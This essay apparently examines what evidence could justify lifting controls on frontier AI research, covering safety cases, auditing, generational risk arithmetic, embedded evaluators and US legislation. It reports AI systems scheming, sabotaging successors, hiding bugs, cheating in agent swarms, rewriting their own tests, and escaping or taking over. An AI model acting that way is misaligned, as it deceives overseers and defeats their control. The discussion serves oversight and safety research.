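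A company that uses research done by AI as a reason for lifting a control would need to know how often its review process misses serious errors. Bowkis and colleagues propose a red-teaming exercise in which one agent hides errors in a body of research, and a team of people with AI help tries to find them. They also suggest using completed projects whose results the agents could not have learned in training, so that assessors know the right answers. The company should include sound studies too, so that a reviewer who rejects everything doesn't get a perfect score.

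These exercises would measure the detection rate, which is now a matter of opinion, and could reveal some of the blind spots that agents and reviewers share. But they would cover only errors that someone thought to plant or had already discovered. They would miss a false assumption shared by the agents, the reviewers and the red team, so the company would have to allow for that possibility when estimating the chance of a shared blind spot.

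## How long does the evidence last as capabilities grow?

If a company lifts a control because of strong evidence about one model, the decision also covers every later model. The evidence might be that the model passed its behavioural tests, an audit of its internals found no problems, and a red team failed to get past the monitors. Epoch tested GPT-6 Astra in October 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so a company working at that speed would have another model to account for within weeks.

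### What changes between one model and the next

Even a single model changes in use. According to *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026), an assessment of a language model service covers the weights, the standing instructions, the settings for choosing words, the sources the model can consult, the filters, and the rules for routing requests. A change to any of these can invalidate part of the assessment.

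A successor model changes much more. It may be able to hide bugs that its predecessor could write but not hide, which would defeat any safety argument that relies on the model being unable to do so. Its training data will also differ, and Li and colleagues found that the same alignment training can produce different values in models previously trained on different documents. The company will also give it new jobs, such as working in a swarm of agents, where agents that rarely cheat alone may cheat often.

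Successors can also inherit faults that tests of the latest change would miss. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, describe an experiment with Hyperagents, a system in which one agent rewrites both a second agent and its own method of making improvements. Researchers planted tasks in the benchmark that led the system to add a standing instruction to skip a security check on websites. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on a clean benchmark. A fault in a model's weights would be harder to find than this one, which was in written instructions that people can search.

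Reliability engineers face the same problem when a machine is redesigned. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) warns that data from an old system are often a poor guide to the changed one, and that engineers rarely get enough experience with the new system to correct the error. It recommends asking experts how much the change will affect reliability. For AI, that would mean asking how much a jump in capability affects the chance of scheming, and experts have very little evidence for an answer.

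### A method that has worked before

The company might reply that it is vouching for its method of training and auditing models, which has worked on several generations. Pu and colleagues argue that this claim needs its own evidence, because a good successor doesn't show that the procedure behind it is sound. They propose comparing two improvement procedures by starting both from the same model with the same budget, then testing the successors. They cite a review that found 26 studies claiming to improve an improvement procedure, only four of which had compared the old and new procedures in this way.

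A track record of a few models also proves little. If a method has worked on all five models so far, its true failure rate could still be as high as 45% at 95% confidence. After ten models, it could be as high as 26%. To show a failure rate below 1%, a company would need about 300 successes in a row. These figures assume the models are random draws from one population, but each model is more capable than the last and probably harder to check. They also count a model as a success if nobody caught it misbehaving.

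A company could instead try its method on hundreds of small models with planted flaws. That would provide enough models, but only weak ones. Bowkis and colleagues point out that researchers can reliably test alignment methods only on models weaker than people, and that misbehaviour in these models is often easy to catch because they write down what they intend. A better test would be for the company to write down the misbehaviour rates and audit results it expects before training each model. Several correct predictions across large jumps in capability would show that the company partly understands what the method does, though a model that began to scheme might break the pattern without warning.

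### Multiplying along the chain

In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, each generation of agents helps supply the evidence that the next one is safe. The plan starts with agents that are not scheming and relies on the gap in capability staying small at each step. If *q*ₖ is the chance that generation *k* is safe given that all the earlier ones were, the chance that *n* generations in a row are safe is

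*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ.

| Chance that each generation is safe | Five generations | Ten generations | Twenty generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 98% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |

The table treats failures as independent, so the chance of failure is the same at every step, however many earlier generations were safe. If failures share a cause, the true chance that all ten generations are safe could be higher. Suppose the 1% is the chance that the company's method never worked. A safe first generation would then show that the method works, so the chance that all ten are safe would still be 99%.

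The true figure could also be worse. If the risk rises by one percentage point per generation, from 1% for the first to 10% for the tenth, the chance that all ten are safe is only 57%. Bowkis and colleagues also require that people be able to judge the new agents' research well enough to assess the next generation. If each step has a 99% chance of meeting each requirement, the figure for ten generations falls from 90% to 82%.

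Suppose each generation of models has a 5% chance of being unsafe, and an unsafe model does lasting damage unless the company catches it first. The chance of getting through ten generations without lasting damage is then about 60%. It rises to about 90% if the company catches 80% of the unsafe models in time and goes back to a model it can trust. This calculation fails if an unsafe model has already corrupted the tools that the company uses to catch the next one.

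An unsafe generation doesn't always cause a catastrophe, so these are not figures for catastrophic risk. A cautious company could still apply a 1% annual limit to the chance of any unsafe generation. With four generations a year, each would then have to be 99.75% likely to be safe.

### Could more capable models improve the evidence?

The chain looks much better if the risk falls with each generation, and there are good reasons to think it could. More capable models should audit better and do more useful safety research, and researchers can study some dangers only in models capable enough to pose them. Even the AI Futures Project, which wants much slower progress, sees a benefit in advancing capabilities when it is safe, because people then have more time to use capable AI for safety research.

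Some results support this view. Between 2025 and May 2026, newer models and tools made AI agents better at auditing the Marks model, and Claude Opus 5.5 cheats much less than Opus 5.

Suppose the risk starts at 5% and halves with each generation. The chance that ten generations are all safe is then about 90%, and further generations hardly reduce it. This is the best argument for continuing to advance while the evidence is still weak. But half of the total risk comes from the first generation and another quarter from the second, so the calculation also supports being most careful at the start.

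The risk in each generation falls only if the ability to check models improves faster than models become harder to check. If the risk again starts at 5% but grows by a fifth with each generation, the chance of getting through ten generations without a failure is 24%. OpenAI and METR have found that newer models are already harder to monitor and measure in some ways. Pu and colleagues also describe a study in which AI systems rewrote their own tests and kept doing well on them, while their performance on sealed outside tests got worse.

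Researchers could measure which effect is stronger by giving each generation of auditors the same budget to find comparable planted flaws in the next generation of models, and seeing whether the share found rises or falls. Some of the flaws would have to be ones the newer model was trying as hard as it could to hide, or the test would favour the auditors. AuditBench can't provide this comparison because all its targets are versions of one older model.

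### Evidence time and model time

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) argues that the time available at each stage still matters even if AI does most of the safety work. Evidence about a model can be out of date by the time it is ready if gathering and checking it takes longer than the next model takes to arrive. If a safety case takes 90 days and a new model arrives every 45, two newer models will exist by the time the case is finished. Every decision would then rest on a case for a model that the company has already replaced.

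A waiting period helps because it keeps the new model out of capabilities research while assessors study it. The wait has to be long enough for them to finish. Some of the work already described gives a rough idea of how long that takes.

| Work | Time needed | Fits in 14 days? | Fits in 90 days? | Fits in nine months? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's review of a blind behavioural audit | 2 hours | Yes | Yes | Yes |
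| METR's investigation at OpenAI | 6 days | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Red-teaming part of Anthropic's monitoring | 3 weeks | No | Yes | Yes |
| Clymer's trial of agents working with people | Several months | No | Probably not | Probably |
| Preparing most of the minimum safeguards | Over 2 years | No | No | No |

None of these is a whole safety case. But a company has to prepare the minimum safeguards only once and repeat the audit for every model. It could therefore do the slow work on its methods in advance and use the waiting period only to test the particular model. Anthropic's 14 days would then be enough for a quick check.

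A wait doesn't reduce the assessors' workload. If each case takes 90 days and models still arrive every 45, the assessors will always have two cases in progress. A compute cap would reduce the workload by spacing the models out. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) favours combining a cap with a rule that lets companies use only older models for AI research, because the cap slows progress immediately and the age rule's benefits last longer. The post also considers a freeze, which bars models above a fixed level of capability from AI research. Evidence would last longest under a freeze, since the same models could keep doing the work.

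Loosening a control is likely to shorten model time. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), Tadepalli uses a model in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45.

If AI doubles research labour while computing power stays the same, progress speeds up by 46%, and a 90-day gap between models shrinks to about two months. If computing power also doubles, the gap shrinks to 45 days. METR attributes 80% of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's research to AI, while Tadepalli puts AI's share below half after accounting for growth in computing power. Under either estimate, a company should compare its evidence time with the gap it expects after loosening the control, which may be much shorter than the present one.

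The company could also try to gather evidence faster by giving safety research more computing power. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) simulates a company that takes this computing power from its customers, mostly early on, without reducing the amount used for capabilities research. This cuts a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed to 51%, and a 25% chance to 14%. The best rule tested that also slowed capabilities research lowered the risk by at most one more percentage point. Slowing down gives safety research more time, but it also exposes people for longer to the risk at each level of capability. These figures depend on assumptions about how quickly safety research produces results, and even a 14% risk is far too high to justify lifting a control.

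### Keeping a safety case up to date

Feakins and colleagues describe the safety case as a document that engineers maintain from the start of development until they retire the system. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) warns that even a good case "degrades silently" without a way to keep it valid. The review recommends naming in advance the events that require a reassessment, including model updates, jumps in capability, wider deployment and news of new threats.

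When one of these events happens, someone has to work out which evidence it affects. *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (Jaradat, Graydon and Bate, 2014) proposes labelling each item of evidence with its version and a list of the inputs that produced it. A computer can then find every item that depends on something out of date. For example, a company might train a probe on one model's activations, use the probe in an audit, and use the audit to estimate the chance of scheming. If the model's weights change, the computer would flag the probe, the audit and the estimate.

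Some flagged items don't need a new test. Murphy et al. (2025), in *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines*, distinguish cases where engineers have a method for deciding whether the old evidence still holds from cases where they don't. Without such a method, engineers can redo a check that is easy to repeat, but one that takes a lot of work is a problem. Evidence about AI often has this problem, because new weights affect nearly every item in the case and nobody has a general method for showing that an old audit still applies. Careful labelling will therefore save the most work after small changes, such as a new tool or filter, and the least after a switch to a new model.

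Lee and colleagues describe proposals for dynamic safety cases, which link each claim to live measurements called safety performance indicators. One indicator might be the share of planted sabotage that reviewers catch each week. If it fell below a set level, the claim that depended on it would lapse until someone investigated. But an indicator based on observed misbehaviour would give no warning if a model hid its misbehaviour, so the most useful indicators would measure the safeguards.

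*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests checking each claim as often as the thing it describes changes. Amodei's outline for legislation would require a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, a requirement Lifland supports. The tests will change too, and when they do, Pu and colleagues recommend running the old and new versions on the same saved models, so that assessors can tell an improvement in the models from a change in the test.

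### Loosening a control in steps

A company can lift a control in stages. *We're not ready*, an early proposal for a pause, would end the pause when it was clear how to advance by some amount with negligible risk of catastrophe, then resume it before the risk became more than negligible. These pauses and advances might alternate for decades. The AI Futures Project suggests that a government measure the capabilities of frontier models and use the results to adjust the minimum shares of computing power that companies must devote to customers and safety research.

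A sensible order would begin with the uses in which one undetected mistake does the least lasting damage. The sequence below is an illustration.

| Use of the newest model | What to measure | Finding that restores the control |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research in a sealed datacentre | Escapes by red teams; planted errors that reviewers catch | An escape or an altered log |
| Experiments on small models that staff then delete | Unauthorised runs; planted sabotage that monitors catch | A run nobody can explain |
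| Code and data for the next model, with expert review | Planted sabotage stopped before use; the backlog of reviews | A missed plant, or reviews falling behind |
| Direct changes to the next model's training | Differences from a model trained without this help | A difference nobody can explain |

For the last step, the company could use the paired comparison that Pu and colleagues recommend for improvement procedures. It would train two small successors from the same starting point, one with help from the newest model and the other with help from an older one, and check whether they differ in anything other than capability.

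Each step is another chance to approve something unsafe. If a test wrongly approves 5% of unsafe changes, and a company proposes ten of them, there is about a 40% chance that at least one gets through. Pu and colleagues describe a method that limits the total chance of a wrongful approval by allowing a smaller chance of error at each attempt. With a total limit of 5%, the first attempt might be allowed 2.5%, the second 1.25%, and so on. The company would then need stronger evidence each time it asked, which would discourage it from asking repeatedly until it got lucky. This limit holds only if the tests are relevant and nobody has tampered with them.

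Four steps of 90 days each would take about a year, which is all the time the AI Futures Project expects domestic controls to provide. Several new models would arrive in that year, and each would have to start near the first of the steps. A new model might move through them faster if the company's predictions about it proved right.

### Restoring a control in time

Restoring a control works only if the company notices the problem and acts before the damage reaches the next model. An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board in late May 2026, and the company began stopping the tests on 19 July, about seven weeks later. If a company took that long to act and the agent's data entered a new training run within a month, the next model would already have learned from it. The company could prevent this by keeping the agent's data out of training for longer than it normally takes to detect a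 problem and respond.

Going back to an earlier model may not be enough. Pu and colleagues distinguish rollback, which restores a saved version, from recovery, which also deals with contaminated memories, tools, files and successors, and with effects outside the company. They cite research in which harmful skills survived after someone deleted the material they came from. A company should therefore rehearse recovery before it loosens a control. It could plant a harmless flaw in a line of small models, order a rollback, and check whether later versions still have the flaw.

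Someone also has to be willing to act on early signs of sabotage, which are likely to be ambiguous. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, argues that companies tend not to act on ambiguous evidence. Irving, who also co-wrote the paper by Bowkis and colleagues, was discussing pauses that depend on what competitors do.

The company should agree beforehand on the specific findings that would restore a control, such as an altered log. Each exemption could also expire when a new model arrives, unless the company renews it with fresh evidence. The control would then return if the evidence was late or unclear, without anyone having to decide that something was wrong.

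## Who should judge the evidence?

If a company must submit fresh evidence to keep its exemption from expiring, someone has to decide whether that evidence is good enough. The company has the models, the logs and the staff who understand them, but it also gains the most from a favourable decision and largely controls what anyone else can see. Kwon and Casper point out that a product on the market generates user reports, press coverage and outside research, while a model that stays inside the company generates none of these. American nuclear plants, by contrast, have government inspectors on site with live access to monitoring data.

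Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is a small example of the problem. The public version described a large speed-up from AI that had not yet reached the doubling in Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where it put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. The public wording was defensible, since Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. But METR could point out how close the figure was to the threshold only because Anthropic had let it read the private version.

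### An outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

In a 2025 safety case, Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. The company reasoned that a model would need both a basic awareness of its situation and the stealth of the most skilled people to cause such harm, and that tests showed Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both.

Six outside reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months examining this case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, which they published in April 2026, describes what they had to work with. They read the published paper, the company's safety framework and the model's documentation, and DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started. They still could not determine:

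- whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research
- whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees and products such as Android and Search
- whether the "model" included tools, long-term memory and filters
- how much harm counted as "severe"

A decision to lift a control depends especially on the second and third points. The same model could be fairly safe when answering questions for one team but dangerous when given access to its successor's training code.

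The reviewers also disputed the claim that severe harm requires great stealth. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. This happened without any stealth because the update went through a trusted channel and the ordinary checks failed. An AI agent that can change training code also has a trusted channel. The reviewers thought DeepMind's tests moderately supported the claim that the model lacked such stealth during testing, but only weakly supported the claim that it would lack it in real use.

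The reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing the document but judged it by the standard for a deployment decision, which is harsh if DeepMind meant it as research. DeepMind could probably have answered several of their questions in an afternoon. They recommend that developers tell reviewers what decision a safety case supports, what system and setting it covers, how long it stays valid and which parts are weakest. Reviewers should work out for themselves how the system could cause harm before they read the developer's account, and should try to show that the system is unsafe. A developer that withholds evidence should disclose that the evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers.

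This single round of review took about four months of one person's work. Six people working full time would have needed nearly three weeks, which is longer than Anthropic's 14-day waiting period and leaves no time for the developer to reply.

### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators can ask the questions that DeepMind's reviewers had to leave open. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every frontier company take them on, and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever the others did. Anthropic announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started receiving employee-like access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises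 in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture.

*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions but can require it to redact sensitive details, a right Anthropic used heavily in METR's study of how much AI is speeding up the company's research. According to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on that study and interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the METR staff did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

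In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR explains that it could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and state whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers can see where the gaps are, but they cannot check METR's reasoning. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second team might have reached a different conclusion.

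SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too small and too close to the company, and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

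METR's findings are some evidence against the charge that it is too close to Anthropic. It faulted the company's February risk report, and on 5 November it said it was plausible that Anthropic's models had already met the threshold for automated research, five days before Anthropic announced that the threshold had been met. The objection that METR lacks authority is harder to answer. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks, but Anthropic, unlike a bank, can dismiss them. METR can tell the public that a model is dangerous, but it cannot stop Anthropic from using it.

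### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a two-page voluntary agreement with four layers of checks. The companies agreed on dates for these checks at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December.

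| Layer | Date |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment | Roadmap by 31 December 2026, minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team that checks those controls | 31 December 2026 |
| An external auditor who assesses whether the controls work | Company hires one by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent board committee that oversees the rest | Aims to meet by 31 January 2027 |

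Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The order of the other deadlines is also awkward, because companies must hire their auditors a month before they need minimum standards in place, and the standards will be the companies' own. The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* commits the companies only to "aim" for the board meeting.

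The accord covers training as well as deployment, so an auditor could examine the models a company uses for research. But showing that the monitors work would not settle whether a waiting period is still necessary. If the auditor found that the monitors do not work, the finding would go to the company's own board, which is supposed to make sure someone fixes them. The accord gives nobody outside the company the power to halt the research in the meantime.

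### Who has to prove what

A judge with legal power would also need a rule for deciding when the evidence doesn't settle the question. In the invented example from the discussion of behavioural tests, a model that passes has about a 4.5% chance of scheming. On that evidence, the developer would have to wait if it had to show that the chance was below 1%, but could go ahead if the government had to show that the model was probably scheming.

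The proposals before Congress differ similarly. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The developer would carry the burden of proof, and doubt would delay the release.

A draft bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers and Politico published on 16 October would put the burden of proof on the government. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court that the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. It would also have to involve either death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion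 in damage. These thresholds mirror those in California's AI laws.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, adds that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to weigh how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the court to weigh the harm of *not* blocking it. Amodei's outline of 30 November puts more of the burden on developers, because it would hold back models whose safety measures had not kept up with their capabilities.

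The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, falls between the two because developers would have to submit to scrutiny but would not need to get approval first. It grew out of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft with provisions on independent verification and whistleblowers. Hashim writes that the FRONTIER Act requires outside evaluators to assess companies' models and practices for catastrophic risk and, unlike Anthropic's draft, does not let them certify themselves. Transformer reports that Trahan's revised version would let the government block dangerous models but sets no binding federal safety standards.

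| Proposal | If the evidence is unclear | Effect on internal research use |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | The developer waits | None before release, unless the law counts internal use as release |
| FRONTIER Act | The developer can probably proceed | Evaluators could examine research practices, but no approval is necessary |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | The developer can proceed | The government could block internal use, but only for an imminent risk |

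Approval before release comes too late for automated AI research. A company could use a model for months to build its successor and ask for approval only when it wanted to release one of them. Approval would have to come before the model starts capabilities research.

Anthropic's draft covers a model's use as well as its release, and Hashim considers its provisions on automated research better than the FRONTIER Act's. But its test for blocking a model is poorly suited to sabotage. If an agent corrupts its successor's training data, the harm may appear only months later and in a different model. The Commerce Department would struggle to prove that such a risk was imminent until it was too late to prevent the harm. The SAFE AI Act draft would at least put government evaluators inside the companies, where they could see the problem earlier.

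Existing law only partly covers companies' internal use of AI. California and New York both address it, but Kwon and Casper find that the laws leave key terms such as "extensively" undefined. California gives companies 15 days to report an incident, and New York gives them 72 hours. California also protects some whistleblowers, but New York's law has no such protection.

It is still unclear whether the European Union's AI Act covers internal use, according to *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026). The Act applies to providers that put an AI system into service, which could include using it themselves. However, it exempts systems made and used solely for scientific research and development, and a company could argue that this exemption covers a model doing AI research. That argument would be weaker if the company also sells the model.

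### Money, secrecy, expertise and politics

Companies that choose and pay their own auditors can choose lenient ones. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, told Hashim's readers to expect "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point" from unlicensed evaluators. Anthropic's draft forbids payment that depends on the result, but an auditor who hopes for next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. Licensing would set a minimum standard. METR avoids the problem by taking no payment from Anthropic, although it accepted free use of the company's models for the study. A regulator could also assign the auditors and collect the fees from the companies.

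Secrecy is harder to remove, because some of it serves the same purpose as the controls. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Publishing that information might have sped up the race that the controls are meant to slow. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies publish some details after a delay and show the most sensitive ones to outsiders under confidentiality agreements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic and read METR's full report. Before anyone lifts a control, a second team should see the unredacted evidence, since METR found so much of it ambiguous.

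Few people are needed by the industry's standards. If each of the accord's six companies produced four new models a year, and each model took as much work as METR's study, about 13 full-time evaluators could cover them. But METR's study mainly concerned the speed of research, and a full safety judgement would take several times as much work. Anthropic wants evaluators who understand how tests go wrong, for example when a model only pretends to share its developers' aims. Many people with that knowledge have worked at the AI companies or know people who do, so strict rules on independence would shrink an already small pool. Mixed teams could help, such as the one for the DeepMind review, which included safety engineers as well as AI specialists. Some of its reviewers had not worked on safety cases before. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, also stresses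 repeatable tests. Less specialised auditors could run those, though companies could also train models to pass them.

Political pressure can push a verdict either way. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president, at the signing of the accord, praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". A regulator under such an administration might lift a control on thin evidence. It might also use a safety finding to punish a company it disliked. Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote its draft with that fear in mind, after the executive branch had targeted the company.

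Anthropic's draft doesn't protect the public from an arbitrary approval the way court review protects a company from an arbitrary ban. A law could provide that protection by requiring the regulator to publish the evaluators' findings before lifting a control, and to explain any decision to overrule them. NIH adopted a similarly open procedure for gene splicing in 1978.

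## Could any evidence be enough?

A regulator that published every finding and explained every decision might still lack the evidence to justify lifting a control. Dario Amodei thinks careful companies can produce such evidence. His critics reply that nobody can produce it yet, that no test ever could, or that a decision this large also needs public consent. Others object that these critics ask too much, because waiting has downsides too.

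### Can the right choices make the risks small?

Amodei thinks the risks of building AI depend on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something seems wrong. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. The risks will never be zero, in his view, but "with the right choices, we can make them very small".

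Amodei also thinks extra time would help more now than it would have in 2023. A pause made little sense then, in his view, because the models of that time could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree. Studying their alignment was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models misbehave in ways worth studying, and he calls them "an almost endless gold mine of insight". The research on sabotage and blackmail supports him, since it needed models capable of both.

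But that doesn't show how far the risk would fall. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Amodei's claim about time is also weaker than his claim about choices, because an extra year or two could "greatly reduce" a risk without making it very small. He has predicted a 10% to 25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization", according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligence. Cutting a 25% risk by four-fifths would greatly reduce it but still leave a 5% risk.

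Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. He doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent AI, even if AI speeds up the research. Scher and colleagues suggest that AI may not shorten the wait by much, because early systems may be too weak to solve the problem quickly, and systems strong enough to solve it would bring more of the danger they were supposed to remove. Since the American lead over China is much shorter than the time needed, Lifland concludes that domestic controls are probably not enough without an international agreement.

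Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely, but he doesn't name a finding that would convince the company. A company can treat almost any bad result as a reason to do more safety work, so outsiders would find it hard to tell when Anthropic should have stopped.

### Westover's case against waiting for a safety case

In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, a post on the AI Futures Project's blog, Westover (2026) argues against relying on safety cases to set the pace of AI development. Under the scheme he criticises, before deploying a model, a company has to convince outside auditors that the model will not cause harm or escape human control. If they are not convinced, the company halts development until it has dealt with their concerns.

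His main objection is that nobody knows how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, "even in theory". Auditors would have to make unprincipled judgements about complicated documents, under great pressure to let progress continue. Companies would then carry on dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval". Auditors might also favour some companies over others for reasons unrelated to safety.

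The debate-based sketch by Buhl and colleagues is a partial answer because it sets out how such a case could be made in theory. But it depends on evidence that a model is not holding back during training, and nobody knows how to get that evidence reliably. Westover is therefore close to right about theory and entirely right about current practice.

He doesn't think better auditors would be enough. Even if a magic box always knew whether deploying a model in a certain way would cause direct harm, he would not let the box alone set the pace. Thieves could steal a dangerous model, or the recipe for it, before the company asked to deploy it. Rivals would also find it hard to believe a promise to stop later, while they can see what a company gives up by slowing down now. And if deployment triggers the review, companies have a reason to keep their models private and to avoid tests in which the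 models might misbehave, which would leave the public less aware of what AI can do.

Westover compares the scheme to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is may find the brakes weaker than expected.

Some of this applies only to a rule about deployment. Amodei's proposal would also cover training and call for improvements in security as well as safety, so it would address theft, at least in theory. The problem of stopping too late remains, and automated research makes it worse. If AI doubles the speed of progress, a company that takes three months to stop will make twice as much progress in that time.

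The rules Westover prefers do not require anyone to judge whether a model is safe. As a stopgap, he suggests one or more of the following:

- a six-month wait before companies may use a new model for AI research
- a ban on using any model made after January 2026 for AI research
- a cap on spending on computing power for AI research, at zero or at 10% of its level at the end of 2026

Meanwhile, companies would secure themselves against hostile states, and researchers would develop a science of risk assessment. Governments would try to agree on an international ban lasting until there was a science of building powerful AI safely. If that failed, Westover would have the United States sabotage Chinese AI development to gain time. His summary leaves out how China might respond, which seems a large omission because both countries have nuclear weapons.

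These rules only postpone the difficult judgement. Somebody would eventually have to decide whether the new science was good enough, and companies would press for a favourable answer then too. But the judges would have better tools and wouldn't have a finished model waiting for approval. Lifland shares Westover's doubts but still wants governments to have the power to block models now, because he trusts the companies' own judgement even less.

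Westover thinks current evidence can justify *imposing* controls. He believes the attack on Hugging Face and the companies' embarrassing security failures already show that full speed is unsafe. A few incidents are enough to show this, but lifting a control requires evidence about everything that might still go wrong.

### The test that nobody can run

Even a mature science of risk assessment would face an objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to the book, divides the development of AI at a single point. Before it, an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist correction. After it, the AI is strong enough to do so. They argue that developers have to align the AI Before, and that the alignment has to hold After. Developers can test it only Before, because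 if a test After goes wrong, nobody will be left to learn from it.

Yudkowsky had earlier called this the need to get alignment right on the "first critical try", a phrase discussed in *Do we have a plan for the “first critical try” problem?* Tests may be small or artificial, but they also don't give their subject the options that real power would. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine testing whether a co-worker, Bob, would make a good dictator by putting him in pretend charge of a town. If Bob behaves well, it may be because the townspeople can still beat him up.

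Developers could try to trick a weak AI into thinking it had a real chance to take over. But an AI that falls for this differs from one that finds a real opportunity and understands it in detail. To draw conclusions about the second AI from the first, developers need a theory of how an AI's mind changes as it becomes more capable, and they can't test that theory in the conditions where it matters most.

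A theory can also pass a huge number of tests and still fail outside their range. Newton's mechanics made very accurate predictions for two centuries, but it fails near the speed of light. Before Einstein, the warnings were small anomalies, such as a discrepancy in the orbit of Mercury. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a regulator who has to forbid a near-light-speed mission because of Mercury's orbit, even though almost all the other evidence favours the scientists. They doubt that a real regulator would know to refuse.

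Carlsmith (2024) replies in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* that having only one try isn't alarming in itself. Someone drinking a bottle of water has only one try at not being poisoned by it, but poison is very unlikely. People have also done difficult things correctly the first time, such as landing on the Moon, after learning enough in safer conditions that were similar enough. And developers can learn from failures that don't kill everyone, for example by catching an AI that attempts a takeover and fails.

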